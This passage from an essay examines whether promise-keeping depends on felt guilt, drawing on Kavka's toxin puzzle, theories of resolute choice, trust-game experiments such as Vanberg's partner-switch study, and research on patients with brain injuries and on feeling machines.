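The traveller wanted to be someone who pays because it would get him out of the desert. Now he is out. The driver can't take back the lift, nobody else will hear what the traveller does, and paying would leave him $1,000 poorer and gain him nothing. Walking away seems to serve his own aims best. He could have worked this out in the desert, so it is hard to see how he could have promised sincerely. The disposition is no longer useful by the time he has to act on it, so something else has to sustain it. In Frank's theory, the obvious candidate is a feeling.

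In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

By the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin won't change which. You will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe.

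The traveller faces the same problem, with the driver in place of the scanner and $1,000 in place of the illness. He has every reason to intend to pay, but apparently no reason to pay once he is safe. Kavka points out that you would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, and the traveller would gladly give $1,000 for his life. In both cases, the obstacle is the lack of a reason to follow through once doing so can no longer bring any benefit, rather than fear of the illness or the payment.

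In Kavka's story, your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a reason to drink. You could hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or sign a contract that would give all your money to a political party you dislike if you don't. You could also promise someone who won't release you from the promise that you will drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, then finds that the billionaire's contract forbids all such arrangements.

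Kavka thus counts a promise to another person among the things that could give you a reason to drink. But the traveller has made such a promise, and no contract forbids it. If he is committed in Sen's sense, having given his word gives him a reason to pay, so he can intend to pay and say so truthfully. The puzzle returns only for a traveller who sees his promise merely as a way of getting to the city. The puzzle is a serious problem for theories that try to derive promise-keeping from self-interest, but much less serious for a theory that lets the agent care about his word from the start. Kavka doesn't say how the promise would motivate you. It might do so through guilt, but the puzzle doesn't require that.

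### Making oneself irrational

Gauthier argues that since it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, it is rational to act as one. A story of Parfit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casts doubt on that inference. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so that they can't describe the robber's car to the police, who are about 15 minutes away. He takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and inviting the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come.

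It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he says under its influence is irrational. So the benefits of having a disposition don't show that acting on it is rational. A drug that would make the traveller pay would have been worth almost any price he could afford, but paying could still be a mistake by the standards he had before he took it.

This is a good argument against Gauthier's inference, but it doesn't undermine the traveller's credibility. If the driver knew about the drug, she would happily give him a lift, because he would pay and she doesn't care whether paying is rational. The robbery also shows that a commitment has little to do with the prospect of suffering. The robber could control the father by threatening something he dreaded, until the drug made the father stop responding to the threat.

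Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, argue that Frank's theory, especially after later revisions, commits him to a version of constrained maximization. They endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's 1994 criticism of Gauthier, that games which allow constrained maximization make no consistent mathematical sense, and extend it to Frank.

The trust game shows the difficulty. Game theorists usually take a player's payoffs to include everything he cares about. If cheating is worth 14 to B and rolling only 10, it is contradictory to add that he prefers to roll. If guilt lowers the value of cheating to 8, his payoff for cheating should have been 8 from the start. B is then playing a different game, in which he takes the better option without constraining himself.

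The criticism weakens Frank's argument wherever he treats an emotion as overriding a person's calculations. It does less to weaken the penalty theory that makes up most of his account, because game theory can represent a conscience as a change in B's payoffs, so Frank can give up constrained maximization without giving up the role of conscience.

Ross and Dumouchel think that Frank identified a real phenomenon but misdescribed it by treating emotions as inner states. In their view, emotions are social signals, governed by a culture's conventions, that help people coordinate on which game to play. Emotions can then work as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Ross and Dumouchel acknowledge that this drastically revises Frank's account.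 Their view also gives no support to the claim that commitment requires felt cost, since an emotion that consists in a public signal can work as a commitment device whatever the person giving the signal feels.

### Two replies

Gauthier and McClennen accept that drinking the toxin brings no benefit and still say that a person who planned to drink it should do so. They argue that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves one best, rather than choosing the most useful action every time. A resolute person gets the billionaire's million dollars and a day of illness, while someone who always does what is best at the moment stays healthy but never gets the money. In the desert example, being resolute means paying $1,000 instead of dying.

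The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on this. Some philosophers think the theory should be rejected because it concludes that one should drink the toxin. Their doubt is understandable, because although the resolute person does better overall, at the moment of drinking he could do better still by pouring the toxin away. It isn't obvious why the merits of a decision procedure should outweigh that.

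Yudkowsky and Soares go further and deny that breaking the promise is better by the traveller's own standards. On their theory, he can't sensibly aim to keep both his life and his $1,000, except when the driver makes a mistake. They add that a causal decision theorist would eagerly bind himself in advance if he could. If it is rational to bind oneself to do something, they argue, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had, without the burden of the binding. They find it odd that following a theory of rationality would mean abandoning it as soon as one can. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to make a plan that it will later be rational to drop.

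A standard complaint is that cases like these merely reward irrational people. One could invent a predictor who rewarded people for always picking the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas the predictors in their cases respond only to what the agent will do. The driver, for example, cares only whether the traveller will pay, however he reaches that decision.

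Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires reasoning about what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. They say that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the theory's main drawback. They add that people seem to manage it well enough when they notice that someone is predicting their behavior.

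### What holds the disposition in place

Neither reply is likely to persuade a selfish man who has already had his lift to the city. But the objection shows only that an agent won't keep its word just because it was once useful to be the sort of agent that does. Something in the agent must lead it to pay when the time comes. Guilt can do this, and so can the drug, a way of deciding that takes the driver's prediction into account, or a concern for one's word that doesn't depend on one's welfare. The objection gives no reason to think that this mechanism must be felt.

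Gauthier and McClennen say more about why resoluteness is rational than about what produces it. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that an agent who carries out an earlier plan needs at least evaluation and memory, and must apply its concepts consistently over time. The traveller, for instance, has to remember the deal and recognise the cash machine as the place where he must carry it out. Even an honest person could fail to meet these requirements, but they are cognitive and don't include suffering.

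It can still matter whether the agent thinks keeping its word is rational. A traveller who regards his honesty as a defect that helps him in the desert but will cost him money in the city has a motive to get rid of it as soon as he arrives, while a traveller whose own standards require him to pay does not. Gauthier's theory and functional decision theory might therefore make promises more reliable if agents followed them, even if critics are right that the theories misuse the word "rational".

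The same objection applies to guilt. Suppose someone at the city limits offers the traveller a free pill that would permanently stop him from feeling guilty about the driver. If he was going to pay only because the guilt would have been worse than losing $1,000, he does best to take the pill and keep the money. He might feel guilty about taking it, but the pill would remove that guilt too. He regards the guilt as a cost, and an agent that reoptimizes will avoid a cost if it can.

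People have no pill that removes guilt, though excuses and self-deception sometimes reduce it. A guilty conscience binds people partly because it hurts and partly because they can't switch it off when it becomes inconvenient. The second condition applies equally to a functional cost that nobody feels. If the agent can delete the penalty at will, the promisee has little protection, but a penalty it can't delete will still apply when payment is due. A traveller who is committed in Sen's sense is different because he would still pay the driver after taking the pill.

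## Do people keep promises because breaking them hurts?

Two kinds of evidence help test whether people keep promises because breaking them feels bad. Experimenters can change the circumstances that should make a promiser feel guilty and see whether he breaks his word more often. They have also studied people whose brain injuries seem to have dulled their guilt.

### Two explanations with the same predictions

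Charness and Dufwenberg recorded their players' choices and asked about their beliefs. B's who thought A expected them to roll were more likely to roll. Messages raised both these second-order beliefs and the share of B's who rolled. Charness and Dufwenberg's model of guilt aversion predicts this, because a promise raises A's expectations.

Vanberg pointed out that the same results would appear if B cared nothing for A's expectations and preferred to keep his word. Every B who made a promise had also raised A's expectations, so comparing B's who promised with B's who didn't cannot separate the two motives. The link between beliefs and choices cannot separate them either, because someone who has already decided to roll, for whatever reason, may assume that other people can guess what he will do. His belief about A's expectations would then follow from his choice instead of causing it. Charness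 and Dufwenberg had acknowledged this possibility.

Vanberg calls the first explanation expectation-based and the second commitment-based. To tell them apart, he needed B's who faced an A whose hopes they had not raised themselves.

### Switching partners

Vanberg's subjects were 192 students in Jena, Germany. His game left out A's decision to trust. Players exchanged short messages in pairs before either knew who would be B, the player who chooses whether to roll, and 79% of the players' messages included a promise to roll. The computer then picked one player from each pair to be B, and B made the choice for the usual payoffs, in euros.

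Before B chose, the computer gave half of the Bs a new partner from another pair. These Bs knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, which they did in 96% of cases. A never learned whether her partner had changed. An A who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to hope for a good outcome whether she faced the person who had made it or a stranger, and B knew this.

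If B rolls to avoid disappointing A, it shouldn't matter who made her the promise. If he rolls because he cares about keeping his own word, he should roll more often when he made the promise himself.

B's who had promised and kept their partner rolled 73% of the time, while B's who had promised but then faced an A holding someone else's promise rolled 54% of the time. Yet the two groups' second-order beliefs averaged 0.80 and 0.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the guilt formula, a B with a belief of 0.80 rolls if his sensitivity to guilt is above 0.50, and a B with a belief of 0.76 rolls if it is above 0.53. For disappointment alone to explain the gap of 19 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the players would need sensitivities between 0.50 and 0.53. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it is hard to believe that so many players would fall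 in that range.

The switched pairs provided another test, because some of the new partners had received a promise from another person and others had received none. B's who had made a promise to someone else recognised that partners without a promise expected less of them. Their average second-order belief was 0.62 for these partners and 0.76 for partners with a promise. But they rolled 52% of the time for partners without a promise and 54% of the time for partners with one, which was not a detectable difference.

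Friendliness toward a chat partner doesn't seem to produce a rate of 73% on its own. Players who chatted without promising anything rolled 52% of the time for their own chat partner and about 55% of the time for a new one. There were few of these players, though, and people who avoid making promises may be unusual in other ways.

The 73% overstates the effect of promising, since about half of these players rolled even for people they had promised nothing. Promising seems to have changed the choice of about one player in five. Beliefs also still predicted choices in Vanberg's statistical models, which could reflect some guilt aversion or just that people assume others can tell what they intend to do. He collected the beliefs after the choices, so some players may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had done.

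### Changing what the promisee can expect

Vanberg tested expectations only with B's whose partners had received promises from someone else. But a promiser might feel responsible for hopes he raised himself and not care about hopes a stranger raised. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer 2017) therefore kept each promiser with his own promisee and varied how much she could expect.

The 280 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. B sent A a message, and A decided whether to stay in the game. The pair then learned whether they would use a reliable device, which gave B a five in six chance of being able to pay A, or an unreliable one, which gave him a one in six chance. If the device let him pay, B could give A nothing, $3, $6, $9 or $12, and each $3 cost him $1. B knew whether he could pay when he chose, but A did not.

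Suppose B has promised the full $12 and A believes him completely. She expects $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. If B is able to pay, he has made the same promise and has the same options at the same cost in both cases, so only A's expectations differ.

B's who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant difference among B's who had made no promise. Among promisers who chose differently for the two devices, 40% gave nothing when the device was unreliable, while fewer than 5% gave nothing when it was reliable. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people dislike disappointing expectations, but mainly ones that their own promises support. They estimate that slightly under half of their subjects had no such aversion.

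Even so, promisers' gifts fell by only about 8% overall when A's possible expectations fell by as much as four fifths. With the unreliable device, even the most trusting A could expect only $2, so a B who only wanted to match her expectations had no reason to give more than $3. The average promiser gave more than twice that. Generosity explains part of this giving, since B's who had promised nothing gave about $4.56 on average across the two devices. Concern for keeping their word may explain some of the rest, though people who make promises may also be more generous to begin with.

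The experiment may understate how much B's minded disappointing A, because A learned after the game whether B had been able to pay. If she found out that he could have given her $12 and gave her nothing, she may have felt let down by much more than $2. B's who foresaw this had a reason to feel guilty even with the unreliable device. On the other hand, each B chose for both devices, which may have encouraged some of them to treat the two cases differently. Ederer and Stremitzer answer this second worry by pointing to similar results from an experiment that gave each person only one of the two conditions.

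### Agreements and one-sided promises

In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) varied both promises and expectations in an experiment with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's game but told players that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. A promisee who will probably end up with a stranger has less reason to expect a good outcome. Among B's who had promised and were not switched, the average second-order belief (what B thought the partner expected) was 0.80 when a switch was unlikely and 0.65 when it was likely.

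These promisers rolled 51% of the time when a switch was unlikely and 58% when it was likely, so higher expectations did not make them more likely to keep their own promises. When a switch was likely, they rolled only 28% of the time for people with someone else's promise, compared with 58% for their own promisees. This is the effect Vanberg found, but larger than in his experiment. When a switch was unlikely, they rolled 47% of the time for people with someone else's promise, which is too close to 51% to count as a difference.

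Neither explanation predicts that people will stop favouring their own promisees when a switch becomes unlikely. The gap closed mainly because B's became more willing to honour strangers' promises when the recipients had higher hopes. The result is a little fragile because the 47% comes from only 47 decisions and the larger gap appeared only in the second half of the session. The experiment supports the commitment-based explanation of why people keep their own promises, but less clearly than Vanberg's did.

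In 2019, another 226 students in the same Rome laboratory played Charness and Dufwenberg's original trust game with Vanberg's switch added. Only B could send a message, and A decided whether to trust before the switch took place. B's who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for their own promisee, 70% for an A who had someone else's promise, and 59% for an A who had none. Their second-order beliefs followed the same order, at 0.70, 0.67 and 0.54. The first two rates do not differ significantly, and both are significantly higher than the third. The expectation-based explanation predicts this pattern, which is the reverse of what Vanberg found.

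| How often B's who had promised rolled | For their own promisee | For an A with someone else's promise | For an A with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, switch unlikely | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, switch likely | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Original trust game, Rome, 2019 | 74% | 70% | 59% |

The 2019 paper suggests that the two games involve different kinds of commitment. In Vanberg's game, either player might get the choice, so they can make a deal in which each agrees to roll if chosen. In the original game, B makes a one-sided promise to someone who has nothing to promise in return. People may honour agreements for their own sake but keep one-sided promises mainly to avoid disappointing others. Another suggestion is that people can attend to only a few motives at once, and a two-way conversation draws their attention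 away from the other person's hopes.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it only after seeing the results. The games also differ in that A, in the original game, gives up a sure payoff by trusting B. B may feel bound by her reliance on him, whoever encouraged it. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment that changed only the messages.

Promisers may also have been more considerate than non-promisers from the start. In the 2019 results, B's who made no promise rolled 29% of the time for their own partners, while B's who had promised something to one person rolled 59% of the time for a stranger who had received no promise. But the promise they had made may instead have carried over to the stranger.

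### Promises that nobody hears

If considerate people make more promises, promisers will behave better than others even if promising doesn't change how anyone behaves. *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ismayilov and Potters intercepted half of the B's messages and told the B's they had done so. When A never saw the message, 35% of B's who had written a promise cooperated, compared with 14% of those who had written something else. But when Ismayilov and Potters ran the game again and banned promises, B's cooperated at least as often. They concluded that trustworthy people tend to make promises, and that the promises had not made them trustworthy.

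Another experiment with intercepted messages gave a conflicting result. B could return any amount to A, and B's who made a promise returned 7.38 on average if their message arrived but only 4.59 if it didn't. B's who made no promise and whose message didn't arrive returned more, at 5.67. A promise that A never saw did not appear to increase what B returned here.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid self-selection by comparing each person's choices with and without a promise. Sixty students in Nanjing played a trust game without promises, then one in which they made a promise that A would never see, and then one in which she did see it. They returned more after an unseen promise than after none, and letting A see the promise did not raise the amount significantly further. An unseen promise can't raise A's hopes, so guilt over disappointing her doesn't explain the increase.

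The students always played the three games in the same order, however, so practice or a change of mood could have contributed to the result. They also knew that the experimenters could compare what they had promised with what they did. And an assurance that never reaches anyone has no promisee, so it is closer to a resolution than to a promise. The experiment shows at most that people like to act consistently with what they have said.

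A would have a reason to rely on a promiser whether promising makes people trustworthy or trustworthy people make promises. The difference may not matter much to her, but it matters for explaining why the promiser keeps his word.

### When the promise itself pays

Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, reduced self-selection by giving everyone, including people who meant to cheat, a reason to promise. Their studies had 4,453 participants, all online workers in the United States. In the first study, workers could take 5 cents outright, or take 15 cents and promise to give back 5 later. Even those who kept the promise ended up with 10 cents, and most people took the larger sum.

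About 95% of the workers who promised gave the 5 cents back. When the experimenters asked for the money without using the word "promise", 74% did. When they left it up to the workers, 33% did.

Guilt over disappointed expectations does not easily explain such a high rate of repayment. In the trust game, B gives up 4 to bring A an average of 10, so he needs only a moderate sensitivity to guilt. Here a promiser who repays gives up 5 cents and the experimenters gain 5 cents. If he thinks they expect him to repay with probability *q*, keeping the money lets them down by 5*q* cents, and with sensitivity *s* he repays only if 5*sq* is greater than 5, or *sq* > 1. Even if he thinks they are certain of being repaid, he would have to mind their losing 5 cents more than he minds losing it himself. If he thinks they have doubts, he would have to be more sensitive still. Other workers, whom Woike and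 Kanngiesser paid to guess accurately, thought on average that only 58% of promisers would repay. A promiser who assumed that the experimenters were equally pessimistic would need a sensitivity above 1.7.

The second study raised the stakes. Of the workers who took 20 cents and promised to give back 10, 98% kept their promise. Of those who took $2 and promised to give back $1, 89% did. If breaking a promise carried a fixed penalty, most of these people would have to mind that penalty more than losing a dollar. The penalty might instead grow with the amount at stake, or they might not have weighed the money against anything. A dollar is still a small temptation, and the study can't show whether they would keep a promise to give back a thousand dollars.

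People might have worried about their reputations with the experimenters, who could offer them work in future. In the third study, some workers thought of a number from 0 to 9 and were to pay nothing back if it matched a number the computer then displayed. Nobody else could know their number, so they could falsely claim a match without being caught. This made little difference to repayment beyond excusing the roughly one in ten workers whose numbers matched. Overall, 73% of workers who had promised to repay did so, compared with 34% of those who had not promised.

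Most students also kept their promises away from a computer screen. In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) offered students outside a German university cafeteria either 1 euro outright, or 4 euros if they promised to return 2 in a sealed envelope at the exit. Nobody could trace an envelope to a particular student, and the people who handed out the money couldn't see the return box. Of those who promised, 63% paid back at least 2 euros, compared with 22% of students who took the 4 euros without making a promise.

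In a second field experiment, researchers asked students to stamp and post an anonymous card within a week in return for 3 euros. Cards arrived on time from 54% of students who had used the word "promise" and 52% of those who had only said they would post the card. The word seems to add little when a person has clearly agreed to do something. The missing cards are harder to interpret, because some students may have forgotten to post them rather than given in to temptation.

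Woike and Kanngiesser also asked people to explain their decisions. Most of those who kept a promise in the first study mentioned norms or the agreement they had made. Woike and Kanngiesser note that this fits the commitment-based explanation better than a fear of disappointing the experimenters, though they don't rule out guilt. People don't always judge their own motives well, and they may write "a promise is a promise" because it sounds respectable, even if they had another reason.

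### What guilt might be about

Evidence for the commitment-based explanation does not always count against the phenomenal reading. Vanberg says that people who keep their word for its own sake may still do so to avoid a negative emotion, which "we might as well refer to as guilt". His experiment tests whether that guilt comes from A's disappointment or, as the commitment-based explanation holds, from breaking the promise.

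So a B who rolls for the person he made a promise to, but not for someone a stranger made a promise to, may dread going back on his word. Or he may feel nothing and simply treat his promise as settling what to do. Switching partners can't distinguish the two because both would make the same choices. The experiments are evidence against the idea that promises bind people only through guilt about disappointing others, but they leave open whether people keep promises because breaking them would feel bad.

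Woike and Kanngiesser gave participants a mood questionnaire after they decided whether to repay. In the first study, people who kept the money scored 3.89 on average for negative feelings, compared with 1.15 for people who repaid. But the gap was not significantly larger among those who had promised, so it may have reflected discomfort about keeping the money rather than about breaking a promise. In the second study, the gap was about 4.5 points among those who had promised and 2.2 among those who hadn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Breaking a promise therefore seems to feel somewhat worse than keeping money one never promised to return.

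The people who felt bad had broken their promises anyway. If guilt deters cheating, the people it deterred are among those who repaid, and their mood afterward is little evidence of how they had expected to feel if they cheated. People who were already in a bad mood may also have been more likely to keep the money. A stronger test would be to weaken people's guilt and see whether they still kept their promises, and the closest thing to that is studying people with brain injuries.

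### When injury dulls guilt

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, usually have weaker emotional responses and feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. If guilt makes people honour trust, these patients should honour it less.

Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, tested six such patients with games about dividing money, including trust games. The patients gave less and were less trustworthy than the comparison groups. The researchers fitted a model to the choices and found that the patients were unusually insensitive to guilt. The patients had normal expectations of what other people would do, and their choices were no more erratic than anyone else's, so neither mistaken beliefs nor general confusion explains the result.

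The model's guilt parameter, though, measures how much a player minds earning more than the other person, not how guilty he feels about breaking a promise. Someone with a low value might not mind earning more but still care about keeping his word.

A larger study, *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino, 2013), had a similar result. It compared ten patients with damage in this region, ten with damage elsewhere in the brain, and ten healthy people. An investor could send up to 9 euros, which the experimenters tripled, and the participant then decided how much to give back. Every participant received the same five transfers, of 0, 3, 5, 7 and 9 euros.

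The ventromedial patients returned 4.10 euros on average and the healthy participants 5.72. If those averages cover all five rounds, investors, who sent 4.80 on average, made a profit from the healthy participants and a loss from the ventromedial patients. The statistical evidence is modest, because the difference across all three groups fell just short of significance, and the patients with damage elsewhere, who returned 4.97, did not differ significantly from either other group. The ventromedial patients still returned more than 70% of what healthy participants did, so whatever they had lost was not their only reason for repaying trust.

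Nobody made a promise in this game, so it can't show how these patients treat their own promises. Failing to reward an investor's generosity isn't the same as breaking an agreement. If Vanberg is right that people respond to promises separately from expectations, the injury might damage one response but not the other.

The patients had other problems besides reduced guilt. They made more errors on the Stroop task, which requires people to suppress an automatic response, and Moretto and colleagues note that damage to this region makes people short-sighted and impulsive. An impulsive person may keep the money even if he would feel terrible later. When the same patients played as investors, they sent human partners 5.8 euros on average, compared with 3.9 for healthy participants. They treated people much as they treated a computer that returned random amounts, whereas the other groups were more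 cautious with people. The injury therefore affected how they handled social risk even when their own honesty was not in question.

The injury also seems to strengthen some emotional reactions. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares two earlier results with ventromedial patients. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others, as one would expect if they felt less horror at the act. But in the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an insulting share of some money and leave both players with nothing, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, seemingly because they reacted too strongly. A loss of emotion alone doesn't explain both results. These patients often have trouble controlling anger, which may be why the same injury can reduce guilt and increase outrage.

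People with psychopathic traits are another natural group to study, because they tend to report little guilt. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* cites a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues of people playing a prisoner's dilemma. Players' self-rated psychopathy correlated with their brain responses to mutual cooperation and to defecting against a partner who had cooperated. But the players weren't deciding whether to keep a promise, so a more useful test would put people with these traits in Vanberg's game. If they favoured their own promisees as much as other people do, strong guilt would look unnecessary for keeping promises.

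On questionnaires about trust and repaying favours, the ventromedial patients' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. They seem to have known the norm but given it less weight when money was at stake. This suggests that knowing a rule is not enough to make people follow it, and that they also need a motive when they choose. Anticipated guilt could be that motive. Moretto and colleagues suggest that the patients may fail to anticipate such emotions, but also that they may be worse at imagining future events of any kind. An injury that weakens both the feeling and its influence on choice can't show whether the same influence could exist without the feeling.

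## Does the feeling matter, or only what it does?

A thought experiment can separate the feeling of guilt from its influence on choice, which brain injuries can't do. In this one, three people play B in the trust game. All three have promised to roll the die, and all would keep or break that promise in exactly the same circumstances.

One B is an ordinary person who would feel guilty if he took the $14. Another is what philosophers, borrowing from *Star Trek*, call a Vulcan, a being that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He sees the die and follows his own train of thought, but nothing he does could make him feel bad. The last B is a philosophical zombie, a being that works just as a human being does but has no experiences.

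The zombie has a state that does everything guilt does in the ordinary person. It makes the $14 less attractive, and if he cheats, it keeps him awake at night and makes him go back and apologise. If A asked how he would feel about cheating her, he would say he would feel terrible. That would be false, but A could predict his behaviour from it as well as she could from an ordinary person's same answer. The Vulcan has no such state, so something else must make him keep his promise, perhaps the kind of concern for his word that Sen calls commitment.

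### The argument from duplicates

The zombie gives the functionalist reading its simplest argument:

1. How credible a promise is depends on how likely the promiser is to keep it when breaking it would pay, and on what the promisee can find out about that.
2. How likely he is to keep it depends on his causal dispositions, meaning what his internal states would lead him to do in each situation he might face.
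3. A zombie has the same dispositions as the person he duplicates, and A can find out the same things about him.
4. His promise is therefore just as credible as that person's.

Someone who doubts, as Carissa Véliz does, that "moral zombies" can be moral agents may deny that the zombie has promised anything, but A would do just as well by relying on him. However, the argument assumes the zombie's reliability by defining him as a copy of someone reliable. It doesn't show that anyone could build an unfeeling agent that keeps its word as well as a decent person does. The Vulcan is a better guide to that question, because any unfeeling promiser that people are likely to meet will work differently from a human being. The argument covers the Vulcan only if his dispositions match the person's even when the temptation is large, and lacking guilt doesn't guarantee that they will.

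### If feeling has a job of its own

Many philosophers think zombies are impossible. On one such view, guilt is whatever state plays guilt's functional role, so anything that functions like a person also feels guilt like a person. Every functional duplicate of a reliable human promiser could then suffer for breaking its word. This gives the phenomenal reading no independent support, because the view treats the feeling as nothing more than a state with that role. The view also leaves open what to say about agents that function differently, such as the Vulcan, or the firm that records a cost whenever it disappoints a customer.

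The functionalist reading faces a harder problem if consciousness does something in people that nothing else does. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that it lets organisms act deliberately instead of blindly, and Closer To Truth's *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* quotes him as saying that the conscious nature of feelings "is not a neutral trait". If he is right, step 3 is false, because taking the feeling out of a person would remove a cause of that person's behavior. The being left behind would behave differently and might take the $14.

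*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) gives a reason to think that feeling has a function. Living things have several needs at once and can't simply add them up. An animal in a burning building that tracked only its total need could lower the total by avoiding the flames while neglecting its need for oxygen. It has to treat each need as a separate category, and on this account it does so by feeling them differently. Feelings also set priorities. A lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long lecture, but he feels the need to go only at the end, unless it becomes urgent sooner.

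A would probably prefer a B who treated keeping his word as separate from making money. The penalty *c* puts the two on one scale, so a large enough sum always outweighs it, whereas a B who refused to trade one for the other could not be bought. But this separation doesn't require feeling. A program could rule out every option that breaks a promise and then pick the most profitable of the rest. Feelings that prioritize B's most urgent need could also work against A, because B may stop feeling bound by his promise when he badly needs the money.

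Suppose that no unfeeling mechanism could make a promiser reliable. Feeling would then be necessary in fact, and A would be right to deal only with promisers that feel. She would still want the feeling for its effect on what they do. If B had the feeling but some quirk of his brain kept it from affecting his choices, it would be no use to her. If someone later found an unfeeling mechanism that made promisers just as reliable, she would lose nothing by relying on that instead.

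### Can a promiser argue his guilt away?

A defender of the phenomenal reading can still argue that pain is unusually good at holding people to their commitments. A toothache doesn't stop when the dentist explains that it is harmless. B can think of reasons why his promise to A doesn't count: she is better off than he is, she half expected him to cheat, and it is the experimenters' money anyway. If only a belief that he ought to roll keeps him to his promise, any of these reasons might lead him to revise that belief. If he also dreads the guilt, he has to overcome the dread as well. The patients with dulled guilt fit this account, since they seemed to know the norm as well as anyone and still gave back less.

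Unlike toothache, however, guilt usually involves the thought that one has done something wrong, as Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) point out in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*. B can't argue the pain of guilt away directly, but if he persuades himself that his promise lapsed when A was rude to him, he no longer has that thought, and much of the guilt may go with it. People also put up with pain they can't argue away if the reward is big enough.

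Some constraints are hard to override because a person's reasoning can't change them, even though nobody feels them. No one can stop their pupils from shrinking in bright light by reasoning, and the shrinking doesn't feel like anything. A time lock on a bank vault won't open early, even if the manager has a good reason. An unfelt penalty for breaking promises could be protected in the same way.

The pupil of an eye only has to respond to light, but a constraint on breaking promises has to detect when B has broken one. It also has to excuse him if the road flooded, but not if he just wanted the money. If the excuse depends on B's own judgement, he can escape the constraint by fooling himself. If it depends on a crude test, the constraint will hold him to promises that A would want him to drop. Making the penalty hurt doesn't solve this problem, which affects guilt and unfelt penalties alike.

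### Something to lose

Another possible objection is that a penalty in a program is just a number, which a machine has no more reason to care about than any other. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask what would allow machines to care about what they do. They propose machines that must keep their internal states within safe limits, a process called homeostasis in living things, which regulate their body temperature this way. Nerdist quotes them as saying they would start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". According to *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* in Science News, a robot with a soft skin full of sensors might detect and repair a cut that threatened its insides.

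Damasio suspects that this would change more than the machine's behaviour. He told Science News, in *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, that robots would need a bit of vulnerability to be conscious. If vulnerability brings feeling with it, an agent with real stakes in its promises might have to feel. But the philosopher Delon, in *Agential value*, denies that valence, which is how good or bad a state is for the being in it, requires the capacity to feel. Man and Damasio also allow that their robots might benefit from acting as if they had feelings, even without inner experience in the full human sense.

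A later experiment tested vulnerability by its effects. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network that reads handwritten digits and is itself changed by them. Digits 0 to 4 lower its learning rate (how much it adjusts after each example), and digits 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, the network labels a digit, then accepts or rejects its effect after checking which choice would make it better at reading the digits it has recently seen. If it misreads a digit, it may also wrongly predict the digit's effect on its learning rate.

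The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a zero might count as a nine. When they made no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. When they made one swap for every 100 digits, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the vulnerable one continued to improve. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate, so being able to adjust the rate at all may explain much of its advantage. Whatever the explanation, the network need not have felt threatened.

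A robot can also have something to lose without risking it by breaking a promise. If it cares about its own survival, it has a reason to break any promise that endangers it. Man and Damasio propose empathy as a safeguard, expecting a robot to behave ethically if its feelings depend on the feelings of others. In the trust game, empathy would give B the affection for A that Hirshleifer described, but no special concern about having made a promise. If he met someone who needed the money more than A did, empathy might lead him to break his promise to A.

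To make promises credible, a designer would have to tie the vulnerability to breaking them, for instance by making each broken promise slow the machine's learning. Such a penalty might be harder for the machine to remove than a number in a table, particularly if the machine couldn't work without the part the penalty acts on. A would gain from this, and the gain would come from how the designer built the penalty in.

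### Guilt without reform

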